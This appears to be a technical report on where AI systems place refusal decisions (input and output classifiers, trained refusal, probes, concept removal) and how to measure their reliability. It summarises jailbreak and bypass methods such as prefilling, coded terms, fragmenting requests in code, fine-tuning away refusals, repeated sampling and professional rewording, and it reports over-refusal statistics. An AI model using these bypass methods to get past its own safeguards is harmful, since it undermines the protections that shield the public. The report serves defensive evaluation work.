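# Where in the Generation Pipeline Refusal Decisions Are Most Reliable

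## Four places where an AI system can refuse

Chat assistants, image generators and voice assistants all refuse some requests, including those for help with weapons, malicious software and sexual images of children. The refusal decision is the point at which the system determines that it will not provide the requested content. Developers can place this decision in a classifier that checks the request, in the trained behaviour of the generating model, in a classifier that checks the response, or in the model's weights, by trying to remove the unwanted content from them. Large services usually combine several of these. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a defence against cyber misuse that combines refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and a later review of usage that can lead to action against offenders.

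A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. The model writes its response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each token, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, which depend on all the text so far and are normally discarded after use. A classifier takes in content and returns a score, such as an estimate of how likely the content is to break a policy. The system blocks the content when the score passes a threshold the operator has chosen. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes its safety classifiers as smaller automated systems that detect when Claude Fable 5 receives a forbidden biology task or produces a harmful output.

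### One request to a text assistant

Suppose someone asks a hosted assistant (one that runs on the provider's computers) for instructions for making a chemical weapon. The service combines the message with the earlier conversation, the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), and often files or search results.

An input classifier is a separate model that judges the request before the main model generates anything. Developers choose how much of the request it reads. In Foundry, a platform businesses use to access AI models, Microsoft by default checks only the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on its Fable models cover everything the model reads, including memory, web results and files, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

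When the input classifier flags the weapon request, the main model never answers it. A program that calls Microsoft's service receives an error code, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. In the Claude apps, a user whose request trips a Fable classifier will usually see a notice and then an answer from a less capable model, labelled with that model's name. This still counts as a refusal decision for the first model, and the second model's own safeguards may block the request again. If the user turns off automatic switching, the classifier stays on and a blocked request pauses the conversation.

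The provider controls the classifier and sometimes shares that control with selected customers. Microsoft lets only approved customers turn off its harm filters, though others can adjust how severe content must be before a filter acts. Anthropic gives life-science professionals more permissive biology safeguards through a verification programme.

If the classifier lets the request through, the main model may still decline. Trained refusal is behaviour that this model learned in training. The same weights that could produce the instructions produce the refusal, token by token, without a separate component. The model works from the whole conversation as the service has assembled it, plus whatever it has already written, so it can start to comply and then break off, or answer the harmless part of a question and decline the rest. The user sees a refusal in ordinary prose. Anthropic's *Handle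 streaming refusals* explains that a classifier's block carries a machine-readable label but the model's own refusal does not. Programmers therefore have to handle the model's refusals separately.

No ordinary user setting removes trained refusal, although a provider can change which requests the model refuses from particular users. OpenAI makes its Astra model refuse a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. Removing the behaviour requires changing the model's weights or interfering with its activations. The usual method is fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on new data.

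A jailbreak is an input built to get content that the system is meant to refuse. If the user wraps the weapon request in a jailbreak that works on both the input classifier and the model, the model begins to write. An output classifier judges the generated content without seeing the request, while an exchange classifier judges the two together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier at Anthropic that first assesses the prompt alone, then reassesses the exchange after each batch of response tokens. A single flag stops any further output.

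What the user sees at this stage depends on how the text is delivered. Many assistants stream their answers, sending each piece of text as soon as it is generated, so a late block leaves the start of the answer on the screen. Without streaming, Microsoft's service normally returns no text when the filter catches the response. Anthropic's programming interface ends the stream with the stop reason "refusal" and names the policy category. The developer must then remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or further messages will keep failing. The response still carries a success code, so a company that monitors only its error rate will not notice these refusals.

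A classifier is also separate software that can fail on its own. If Microsoft's filtering system is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and the only sign is an error message in the accompanying data. Trained refusal cannot go offline separately from the model.

Concept removal belongs at the end of this list, although the developer does it before anyone uses the model. It means changing a model's weights, or its training data, so that it cannot produce certain content. If it worked perfectly, the weapon request could pass every check and still yield nothing of use. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for models whose weights an attacker can alter, calls such safeguards "ignorance-based" and treats them as an alternative to refusals. The developer decides in advance for every user, so the decision cannot depend on who is asking or why. The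 user may get a vague or mistaken answer, with no sign that the developer removed the content deliberately.

Fortune (2026) reported that one safeguard in Claude Fable 5, at its launch, deliberately weakened answers on AI development work without telling the user. Anthropic now lists frontier model development among the areas where users can see the model change when a request is blocked.

| Place | What it reads | When it acts | What the user notices | Who can switch it off |
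|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The latest message, or everything the model will read | Before the model writes | An error, a notice, or another model's answer | The provider; on some services, approved customers |
| Trained refusal | The whole conversation and the answer so far | While the model writes | A refusal in ordinary text | Anyone who can fine-tune or alter the model |
| Output or exchange classifier | The response alone, or the response with its request | While the model writes, or before delivery | An answer that stops partway, or none | The provider; on some services, approved customers |
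| Concept removal | Nothing at the time of the request | Before release | Often only a poor answer | Anyone who can train the missing content back in |

### Place and information

A classifier's position in the pipeline does not settle what information it has. An output classifier acts late, when the harmful text already exists, and may still be unable to recognise it. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". Read alone, the response looks like cookery; the request that set up the code gives it away. (Some disguises need no such key. A classifier can decode a standard encoding such as base64 without the request.)

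The input classifier has the opposite gap, since it receives the question but not the answer. Cunningham and colleagues also describe attacks that scatter fragments of a harmful question through a long piece of computer code, where they often become recognisable only after the model has started to put them together. Anthropic attributes part of its earlier system's weakness to using separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, because the attacks hid the harm in the link between the two. To fix this, the researchers gave their standard input classifier the response as well.

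Probes also show why location is a poor guide. A probe is a small classifier that reads the generating model's internal activations instead of its text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The activations at each token reflect the request and the response so far, so the probe has roughly the same information as an exchange classifier. It needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations.

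A probe reads the model's internal activations but does not change the model's behaviour. It produces a score that the surrounding system acts on. In Anthropic's system, a high score sends the exchange to a larger classifier for a second judgement. OpenAI has also added what it calls activation classifiers to its defences against cyber misuse. When choosing among the four places, a probe belongs with the classifiers because whoever runs the model can remove it without any training. However, it needs access to the activations, which a company that rents a model through an ordinary API does not receive.

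Agents, systems that let a model operate software tools, add more points where a classifier can check content. In addition to checks on user input and final output, Microsoft offers checks, still in preview, on what an agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns. Microsoft estimates that each point adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds of delay. The agent's settings also replace those of the underlying model. If a customer sets up a violence filter on a model, then builds an agent with no violence check on tool calls, those calls are not checked for violence.

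### Image generators and voice assistants

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps, guided by a numerical representation of the user's text, until a picture is left. A diffusion model outputs an image, so it has no natural way to decline in words. When an image service explains a refusal in a sentence, that sentence comes from another part of the system, either a language model or a fixed message.

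OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes such a path. Checks based on a language model assess the request before it reaches the image model and refuse it if it violates policy. A monitor that handles both text and images then examines everything the user has supplied. It has to consider uploads and instructions together, because an innocent photograph and a short editing instruction can combine to produce a forbidden picture. The same monitor examines the finished image before the user sees it. At this stage the service can withhold the whole image, whereas a user reading streamed text may see part of the output before a check stops it. How much each layer catches has to be measured. OpenAI also uses classifiers to reduce explicit material in the training data, which is a partial form of concept removal.

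OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers voice models that listen and talk continuously, without waiting for the speaker to finish. Because the answer may begin before the request is complete, the system checks both sides of the conversation as it unfolds, though it cannot take back words the user has already heard. If it detects a problem, it can steer or interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call.

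The voice models are also trained to refuse some requests, and they can pass harder work to other OpenAI models, whose safety training then shapes the result. Text safeguards do not automatically apply to audio. Microsoft's guardrails, for example, cover the other models it sells directly but not the inputs and outputs of audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text.

### What the attacker can reach

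An attacker's access determines which of these decisions they can undo. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes query access, where the attacker can only send inputs to a running service, from model control, where the attacker can change the model's parameters. NIST counts both fine-tuning services and downloadable weights as model control. A comparison of refusal decisions needs to separate the two, because the provider's classifiers can stay in place when the attacker uses a fine-tuning service, but not when the attacker downloads the weights.

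At the lowest level, the attacker sends prompts and reads the responses. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) assumes a strict version of this, with a single prompt, a single response, and no access to the weights, the system prompt or the details of any classifier. Actual attackers can also adjust their prompts and try again. Either way, the attacker must get past all the safeguards the provider has installed to reach the content.

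At the middle level, the attacker is a customer of a fine-tuning service who uploads training examples and then uses the copy of the model that the provider trains on them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this attacker as able only to upload data and observe outputs. That access is enough to put trained refusal at risk, but the provider still holds the weights and can screen the uploaded data, repair the model after fine-tuning, and keep using its input and output classifiers with the altered copy.

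At the highest level of access, the attacker has the model's weights, either because anyone can download them or because the attacker stole them. The attacker can then run the model on private hardware without any classifier or probe that came with it. Only trained refusal and concept removal are part of the weights, and the attacker can try to undo them with further training. Hossain and colleagues base their tests on this worst case, with full access to the weights and internal representations.

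### Three tests of a refusal decision

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attacker gets the content within a stated number of tries. Rates measured with one try and with a thousand are not comparable. Testers can attack the whole service or the model alone, and the MLCommons benchmark can run against either. A low rate for a whole service does not show which of its layers refused.

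The false refusal rate measures how often a system refuses requests that the policy allows, such as a student's toxicology question that a weapons classifier flags. A system that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so neither rate means much without the other. Changing the refusal threshold generally lowers one rate and raises the other. In practice, how to interpret both rates also depends on how rare harmful requests are.

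A good result is robust if it holds when requests are reworded and when the model is fine-tuned. The same request may come back in another language, as a story, or in code. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by design or by accident, for instance when a developer adapts a model to a harmless task. Hossain and colleagues count an attack on the weights as successful only if the model becomes more willing to answer harmful requests and keeps most of its general ability, because a damaged model may comply with everything and still be of little help to anyone.

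## How to measure whether a refusal decision is reliable

A test of a refusal decision sorts exchanges into four groups. The system may block a harmful exchange (a true positive, TP) or let it through (a false negative, FN). It may also block an exchange that the policy allows (a false positive, FP) or let it through (a true negative, TN). Three of the standard measures are ratios of these counts:

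- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful exchanges that the system blocks.
- False refusal rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of allowed exchanges that the system blocks.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of blocks that are correct.

The attack success rate needs a count of its own, because an attacker can try more than once. For n harmful targets and up to K tries at each:

- Attack success rate within K tries = (targets with at least one success) / n.

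Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the figure is the share of the attacker's goals reached, not the share of attacks that work. They also found that some lists of targets contain requests few people would forbid. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts includes a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, and a model that answers it counts as jailbroken. They judged only one of the ten prompts on political activity to be a clear breach of OpenAI's policy.

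### Comparing two defences

A classifier's recall and false refusal rate both change with its threshold. A fair comparison of two classifiers therefore sets their thresholds to give the same false refusal rate on the same innocent traffic, then compares recall or attack success. For example, suppose classifier A catches 90% of harmful exchanges at a false refusal rate of 0.1%, and classifier B catches 95% at a rate of 1%. These figures don't show which classifier is better, because A might catch 97% if its threshold were lowered until it also refused 1% of innocent exchanges.

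Trained refusal and instructions added to the prompt have no threshold to adjust, so testers often cannot compare these defences at the same false refusal rate. They can still report how often each defence refuses harmless requests and how often it fails to refuse harmful ones, and call one defence better when it does at least as well on both measures.

### When harmful requests are rare

Because most people who use a chat assistant never ask for anything dangerous, even a low false refusal rate can result in low precision. If a service handles 10 million exchanges and 100 of them are harmful, a classifier with 95% recall blocks 95 harmful exchanges. At a false refusal rate of 0.05%, it also blocks about 5,000 innocent ones, so its precision is 95 / (95 + 5,000), or about 1.9%. At 0.38%, it blocks about 38,000 innocent exchanges, and precision falls to 0.25%, with 400 wrong blocks for each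 correct one.

Better recall hardly helps. A classifier that caught all 100 harmful exchanges would raise precision from 1.9% to 2.0%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false refusal rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000. The general formula, with b for the share of exchanges that are harmful, R for recall and F for the false refusal rate, is:

- Precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F).

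On a test set where half the exchanges are harmful, the same classifier (95% recall, 0.05% false refusals) has a precision of 99.9%. An operator can therefore learn almost nothing about live traffic from a precision figure measured on such a set.

A classifier with low precision can still be useful. If a wrong block only sends the user to a less capable model, 5,000 wrong blocks in 10 million exchanges may be acceptable in order to stop 95 requests for weapons. The same classifier would be a very poor basis for closing accounts automatically, since about 98% of the people affected would be innocent. Each further layer may also add false refusals.

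### What XSTest measures

To measure false refusals on live traffic, someone has to read blocked exchanges and decide which were harmless. Researchers often use a fixed set of prompts instead. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, 25 in each of ten types. The types include everyday phrases with a violent word ("kill a Python process"), violence in video games, definitions, and historical events. Another 200 prompts are close copies with an unsafe meaning, included to detect a model that answers everything.

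In early tests, Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model of 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6% when run with its original system prompt. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%. The researchers attributed these refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models reacted to words such as "killing" rather than to the meaning of the sentence.

False refusal rates on XSTest far exceed those on real traffic because every safe prompt in XSTest is a deliberate near miss. Ordinary users mostly ask for recipes, emails and help with code, which look nothing like an attack. If one ordinary request in a hundred were as confusing as an XSTest prompt, and the system never refused the rest, an XSTest rate of 20% would mean a false refusal rate of 0.2% on real traffic. This conversion requires knowing the real share of confusing requests. Some of the prompt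 types are also contrived, as Röttger and colleagues acknowledge. For example, few people ask for a fictional spy's password.

XSTest is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a system than for predicting how many customers will complain. A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one because the prompts are single English sentences, which don't show how a weapons classifier would treat a toxicologist's long technical question. Automatic scoring also adds some noise. A program that looked for apologetic phrases put GPT-4's refusal rate at 13.2%, while hand scoring put it at 8.4%. The program miscounted one reply as a refusal because it began by saying sorry about the death of the user's hamster.

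### The number of tries

If each try at a target succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, that chance is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because it came from a published comparison. In that comparison, a research team reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival, but it allowed its own attack 392 responses per request and the rival one.

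Repetition alone can do much of an attacker's work. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 prompts to a small Llama 2 model with no jailbreak at all, 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses very random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader. (Some of those prompts, as noted, were barely harmful.)

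The number of responses allowed per attack can even change which attack looks stronger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request led one that wraps it in fiction by 32 percentage points, but trailed it by 50 points when both got five candidate responses. The researchers also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

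### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a fixed list of attacks against a defence. It is easy to run and repeat, but the attacks were usually written for a different system. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the attacks to get past the specific defence being tested, as a determined person would.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks came from automated search, reinforcement learning (which trains an attacking model by rewarding success), gradient methods that use the model's internals, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

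| Type of defence | Defences | Success under automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training against known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90%, 94%, 90% and 71%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model |
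| Secret checks unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

For comparison, static attacks had succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, and against MetaSecAlign 2%.

Nasr and colleagues warn that these figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they followed the test procedure in each defence's original paper, so the table should not be used to rank filters against training. Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks. Most of the others target prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. All four filters are prompt-injection detectors. Their failure is a reason for caution about small classifiers in general, but it does not measure how well a classifier recognises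 a request for a weapon.

The filters also faced an unusually well-informed attacker, who received the detector's confidence score after each try. Their false alarms were severe. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary benchmark tasks without a defence but only 39% with PIGuard, the filter that resisted attacks best, and few operators would accept that drop. The defences did slow the attacker down. When the automated search succeeded, it typically needed 13 queries against the undefended Gemini agent and 46 against the same agent with PIGuard.

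Automated attacks can miss weaknesses too. On 29 scenarios that both the automated search and the human participants attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. Companies that hire human testers sometimes measure vulnerabilities found per hour of effort instead of success rate.

### A layered defence under both tests

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) ran static and adaptive tests on the same defences with the same grader, and also measured false refusals. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 300 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public benchmark of forbidden requests. They first tried two other benchmarks but dropped them because the undefended models already refused nearly everything in them,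 which left a defence little to improve.

The study compared four set-ups. The first had no defence. The second, a self-reminder, adds a note after the user's message telling the model to decline harmful requests. The third, spotlighting, puts markers around the user's message and tells the model to treat the text inside them as data. The fourth, a layered defence, combines both additions and then uses the same model as an output classifier. The model rereads its answer in a fresh context, without the request, and replaces it with a refusal if it looks harmful.

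The static test used one fixed prompt per behaviour. In the adaptive test, a third model, Mistral-7B, wrote prompts and revised them based on the replies, with up to ten tries per behaviour.

| Model and defence | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | False refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen, self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen, spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
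| Qwen, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama, self-reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama, spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

On Qwen, the layered defence appeared to stop nine in ten attacks, but attackers elicited almost half of the behaviours within ten tries. It was still clearly better than no defence. On Llama, the static test showed no clear difference between the self-reminder and spotlighting, but spotlighting failed about twice as often under adaptive attack. Someone choosing between the two from the static results alone might have picked spotlighting, the weaker defence.

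On Llama, the self-reminder was sturdier than spotlighting but also refused more of the safe prompts (22.8% against 13.6%). The layered defence has the lowest attack success on both models and the highest false refusals on both. Bayoumi and colleagues argue that its advantage does not come from refusing more, since its refusals of XSTest's unsafe prompts barely changed (88.5% to 90.0% on Qwen). But Qwen already refused most of those prompts, and its refusals of safe ones doubled. At a matched false refusal rate, the advantage of the layered defence might be smaller. By their count, each extra point of false refusals on Qwen came with an 11.7-point fall in adaptive attack success for the self-reminder and only a 2.9-point fall for the layered defence.

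Most of the attacker's gain came from trying again. In a control on 100 behaviours, the attacker learned only that each attempt had failed, not what Qwen had replied. It still defeated 70 behaviours with no defence and 41 with the layered one, compared with 72 and 48 when it could read the replies. Vaguer refusal messages would therefore have protected Qwen very little. If every behaviour had been equally easy and the tries independent, ten tries at the static rate of 34% would have defeated 98% of the behaviours. The attacker actually defeated 74.3%, so some behaviours were probably much harder to obtain than others.

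The check on the response reduced attack success more than the second prompt instruction did. On Qwen, the two instructions together cut static attack success to 18.3%, barely below spotlighting alone, and adding the check cut it to 9.7%. The check caused 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama, though it could add refusals only where the model had already answered. The result depends on how well the model recognises its own harmful output. Adaptive attacks against the same layered design succeeded on 45.0% of behaviours on Qwen and 11.7% on Llama.

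Screening requests first and protecting only the suspicious ones is risky, as an earlier version of the defence shows. To limit false refusals for ordinary users, the researchers had put a "risk gate" in front, a classifier that turned on the extra protection only for prompts it flagged. It passed 116 of the 300 harmful prompts as safe, for a recall of 61%, and those 116 prompts produced 73% of all the successful attacks. The later layers could not catch the gate's misses because they ran only on flagged prompts. The researchers removed the gate and accepted more false refusals.

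These are small models from 2024, and ten tries is not many, so the adaptive rates are better read as minimums for these defences than as estimates for a large commercial service.

### When the grader is wrong

Thousands of responses are too many to read by hand, so a program usually decides whether an attack succeeded. The crudest programs search for refusal phrases and count every response without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data. They measured a 96.0% success rate with phrase matching, but only 2.7% with a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. In one set of 50 final responses, 31 only translated the request back into English.

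More careful graders also err, in different directions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four of them with human labels on 596 responses. A classifier built for HarmBench found 97.4% of the harmful responses, but only 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models used as graders were right in 81% to 94% of the cases they flagged, but found only 6% to 65% of the harmful responses. Adding harmless framing around unchanged harmful text reversed 57% to 100% of the chat models' correct verdicts.

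If a is the true attack success rate in a single-try test, r the grader's recall and f the share of harmless responses it wrongly calls harmful, then on average:

- Measured attack success = r × a + f × (1 − a).

Gao's figures for the HarmBench classifier imply that f is about 16%. A defence with a true attack success rate of 5% would then appear to have a rate of about 20%. Gao suggests multiplying the measured rate by the grader's precision, but here that gives about 17%, which is still far too high. The correction fails because precision falls when successes are rare, just as it does for a classifier on live traffic. In practice f may be lower, since plain refusals are easier to recognise than the mixed responses in that set.

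Using the same grader throughout does not remove the effect of grader error on comparisons, because the grader's error rates can differ from one system to another, as Chouldechova and colleagues show. In their example, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, but a grader that is 80% accurate on each gives 46% for one and 60% for the other. Bayoumi and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in holding that grader error leaves their comparisons unaffected because the same classifier scored every condition. (They used a different HarmBench classifier from the one Gao checked.)

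The more times an attack is tried, the more likely the grader is to record a false success. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, it has about an 18% chance of flagging at least one in ten. The adaptive loop in Bayoumi and colleagues' test stops at the first response the grader flags as harmful, so part of the rise in success rate from static to adaptive attacks may be grader error. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), an attack that allowed up to 10,000 tries per request ranked first in one comparison, but last after the researchers corrected for the grader's precision. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

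Schwinn and colleagues also report that four common graders, including the HarmBench classifier that Gao found 90% accurate, did little better than chance at judging responses to attacks. Much of the gap probably arises because Schwinn and colleagues had people label only responses that another grader had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals. Their figure therefore describes how graders do on disputed cases, while a whole test also contains many easy ones.

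### Answers that are of little use

A jailbreak can get past a refusal and still fail to help the attacker. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a grader that takes this into account:

- Score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A vague or incoherent answer, such as a garbled recipe for a weapon, scores close to zero, like a refusal. On that scale, phrase matching overstated jailbreak success by 0.48 on average compared with human raters, and the new grader overstated it by 0.01. The researchers found that the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals also tended to make models less capable. Such attacks should count for less, because the score should reflect how much they help the attacker.

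The right deduction is now uncertain because two studies disagree about how much jailbreaks reduce a model's performance. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reported accuracy losses of up to 91% on mathematics problems, and more capable models did not lose less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found smaller losses in stronger models when they applied 28 jailbreaks to five newer Claude models on science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance. Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost an average of 7.7%, and only 2% under the strongest attack. They advise developers not to assume that jailbreaks will degrade a model's answers when arguing that a frontier model is safe.

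## Screening the request before generation

To build an input classifier, developers must define what counts as a violation, collect examples of violating and acceptable requests, train or instruct a model to tell them apart, and choose the score at which the system blocks a request. Several companies release such classifiers as open-weight models, usually called guard models, and publish how they made them.

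### Building an input classifier

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how the company Astroware built a guard model in two sizes. Astroware first wrote a policy covering 29 harmful areas, such as chemical weapons, fraud and self-harm, and 17 areas of ordinary use, such as programming and education. It then divided these areas into 2,940 narrow subcategories.

Language models wrote most of the training examples, imitating the style of real prompts. Every harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, with similar vocabulary. The counterpart of arson is fire investigation, where people also ask about accelerants and ignition points. Without such pairs, a classifier can score well on harmful prompts by reacting to single words, and will then refuse fire investigators too. Of the 1.26 million examples, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a forbidden topic, and 17% are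 everyday requests. Astroware also added disguises, such as role-play and claims of authority, to both harmful and harmless examples, so that the classifier would not treat a disguise as proof of harm.

Astroware then fine-tuned the 0.8-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model family from Alibaba. Training took 8 and 31 hours, respectively, on two data-centre chips. The classifier outputs a short label with the verdict and policy area, and the label's probability is the score. Astroware set a separate threshold for each label using examples kept out of training. Separate thresholds can favour recall in high-risk areas and fewer false refusals in areas with many legitimate questions.

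An operator can also skip the fine-tuning and give a general model the policy as text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a rule together with the request and judges whether the request breaks it. The operator can then change the policy by editing a document. The drawback is that models that can interpret a policy are often much larger, as *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Some requests don't fit a yes-or-no verdict. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which a strict mode treats as unsafe and a loose mode treats as safe. The averages in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) use whichever mode did better on each benchmark. An operator has to pick a mode without knowing which will do better, so live results will probably be somewhat worse.

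### Published recall and false refusal rates

On seven public sets of prompts, the smaller HaloGuard caught 90.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe ones. The larger one caught 92.2% and wrongly flagged 4.7%, according to the results table in *HaloGuard 1.0*, though the abstract gives 3.5%. For eight rival models the report lists only F1, a single figure that combines precision and recall:

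- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The larger HaloGuard model averaged 92.1 on this measure. The best competing model, PolyGuard-Qwen, averaged 87.0, while the largest Qwen3Guard averaged 86.2 and Meta's Llama Guard 4 averaged 75.9.

Astroware, which makes HaloGuard, ran these tests itself. It kept the benchmarks' test prompts out of its training data but used the training portions of several benchmarks as examples of style. HaloGuard's widest leads are on two of those, ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity. Astroware also trained HaloGuard on material derived from XSTest, so that benchmark isn't a fair test of its false refusals.

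The 4.3% isn't an estimate for ordinary traffic either. Like XSTest, these benchmarks include many safe prompts that sit close to the line.

In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused significantly more of XSTest's 250 safe prompts when they added OpenAI's moderation filter. The filter checked both requests and responses, so the increase can't all be attributed to input screening.

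The filter gave modest protection. An attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request succeeded on 88% of harmful instructions without the filter and on more than half with it. Yeo and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, which trains the model to work out a user's intent before answering, and they did not adjust the filter to their own policy.

### What early screening offers

The first advantage of screening is that it takes little compute. A small classifier processes the request once and outputs a label of a few tokens, while the main model may generate thousands. Blocking a request also saves the compute needed to answer it.

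Screening the request first also means that the main model produces nothing harmful, so no part of an answer can reach the user before the block. Most guard models are themselves language models, however, and Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found two, from Nvidia and IBM, that sometimes wrote the harmful content instead of a verdict. This matters only if the surrounding software passes the guard model's text to someone, which it has no reason to do.

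The third advantage concerns attacks that act only on the response. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model carry on from there. With no added defence, this worked on 41% of harmful instructions against Llama-3.1-8B and 56% against Qwen-2.5-7B in the tests by Yeo and colleagues. The instructions themselves were in plain words, so an input classifier would have faced its easiest kind of case. (The main model's internal representation of the request also stays intact under such attacks, for reasons that belong with trained refusal.)

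### Unclear intent and professional wording

A request often doesn't reveal what its sender wants. The same question about accelerants may come from an investigator or an arsonist, and no classifier can separate two identical texts. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the child-protection example of a message asking a child to keep a conversation secret, which may come from a stranger or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. Only the sender, the recipient and the rest of the conversation distinguish the two cases.

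Training on paired examples helps when a request's wording reveals its purpose. But people who want harmful content can falsely claim any of the legitimate purposes in Astroware's harmless examples, including journalism, law, history and clinical work.

Zhao and colleagues measured how much a request's framing matters. They took rules from 17 regulatory and policy documents on AI and wrote requests that broke each rule, in 13 language settings. For a second round, they reworded the requests as professional or bureaucratic inquiries with the same forbidden aim. The safe requests in that round also mentioned forbidden topics, but for a permitted purpose.

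| Guard model | Recall, plain requests | Recall, reworded | False refusals, plain requests | False refusals, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 30% | 16% | 4% | 1% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 21% | 22% | 2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 59% | 14% | 16% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% | 4% | 6% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 94% | 72% | 27% | 0% |

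Scores on the plain requests are low partly because the test's rules differ from those the guard models learned. Some of the rules concern how companies should develop and deploy AI, which most guard models were not trained to enforce, and of the six models in the table, only gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each request. The drop from plain to reworded requests is more informative because the underlying rules are the same in both rounds, but the rewording also added context and complexity, making this a harder test than paraphrase alone. The labels came from agreement among five language models, and human annotators agreed with them 81.6% of the time.

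False refusals fell along with recall, which suggests that official-sounding prose lowers these classifiers' scores whatever the request is for. If so, a lower threshold might recover some of the lost recall. gpt-oss-safeguard clearly has some room for a lower threshold, since it wrongly flagged none of the reworded safe requests. Stable recall isn't a good sign by itself. The smallest Llama Guard 3 model's recall went from 46% to 47%, but it also flagged about 45% of safe requests, so it barely distinguished harmful requests from safe ones.

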